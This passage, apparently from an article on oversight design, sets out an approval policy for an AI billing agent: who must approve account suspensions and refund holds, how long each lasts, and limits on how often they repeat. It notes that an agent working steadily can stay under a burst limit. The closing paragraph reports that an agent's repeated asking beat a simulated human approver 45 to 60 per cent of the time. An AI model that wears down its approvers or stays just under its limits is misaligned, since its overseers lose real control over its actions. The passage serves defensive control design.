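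Losing an approval can be just as harmful. CrewAI, another framework, failed to carry out 336 of 672 approved actions after a pause. If one of the lost actions were lifting a suspension, the customer would stay locked out despite the manager's approval. The billing system should therefore store the 9 a.m. end time itself, so the suspension ends without relying on the agent or the approval software.

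### A policy for the billing agent

The policy below gives each provisional step its own permission. The last three rows mark the entries that each view would change.

| | Prepare closure | Hold refunds to the new card | Block all large refunds | Suspend account | Close account |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Approval needed** | None | None; refunds are the agent's job | On-call supervisor | On-call supervisor, or the manager's written permission if nobody answers within 15 minutes and its conditions hold | Manager |
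| **Maximum duration** | Until the manager decides | 24 hours before a second manager must decide | Until 9 a.m. | Until 9 a.m.; unchanged payroll still runs | Permanent |
| **Who is told** | Manager | Manager and customer | Manager and customer | Manager, on-call staff and customer, on her old phone number | Manager and customer |
| **Who can undo it** | Manager | Manager or supervisor | Manager or supervisor | Manager or supervisor; the customer can start the process | Nobody |
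| **If nobody answers** | The draft waits | The refund stays unpaid and goes to the second manager | No block | Starts only under the written permission; lifts at 9 a.m. | The account stays open |
| **How repeats count** | Not counted | Renewals count towards the same 24 hours | One per customer per week | One per customer, and seven hours in total, per 30 days; five a night across all customers | Not applicable |
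| **Same approval: changes** | None | None | *Approval:* manager | *Approval:* manager, every time. *No answer:* no suspension | None |
| **Less approval if reversible: changes** | None | None | *Approval:* none if acting costs less on average than waiting. *No answer:* the block may start | *Approval:* none if acting costs less on average than waiting. *No answer:* may start at once | None |
| **A permission of its own: changes** | None | None | *Approval:* refused unless the manager has given the supervisor this power | *Approval:* the same, and no automatic start unless she has signed the written permission | None |

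As in the earlier example, the written permission requires that the account hold bank details and show all three signs of fraud within an hour. Once an account reaches its suspension limit or the company reaches its nightly limit, a person must approve each further suspension.

The suspension ends automatically because someone can suspend the customer again if necessary. The refund hold doesn't end automatically, because releasing the refund may send money to an intruder who will never return it. The refund request goes to a second manager after a day so that an honest customer doesn't have to wait indefinitely if the first manager is ill.

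The policy limits the number and length of suspensions. A suspension from 2:15 to 9:00 uses six hours and 45 minutes of the seven-hour allowance. If the supervisor lifts it at 3:00, it uses only 45 minutes, but the agent still needs a person's approval to suspend the same account again that month. Without a limit on the number, the agent could lock the customer out for 45 minutes on nine nights. Extra login checks and paused payments should count towards the same limits if together they prevent her from using the account.

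Kodathala and colleagues' gateway counts over a shorter period. By default, it requires a new approval once an agent exceeds five effects or $200 in ten minutes. This stops a sudden burst, but an agent working steadily for seven hours could take 210 actions, or spend $8,400, without exceeding the limit. The billing company therefore needs the nightly limit as well. The gateway also locks out an agent after three rejections, so that it can't keep asking until someone gives in. Despite the gateway's limits on requests, repeated asking succeeded 45 to 60 per cent of the time against a simulated human approver.
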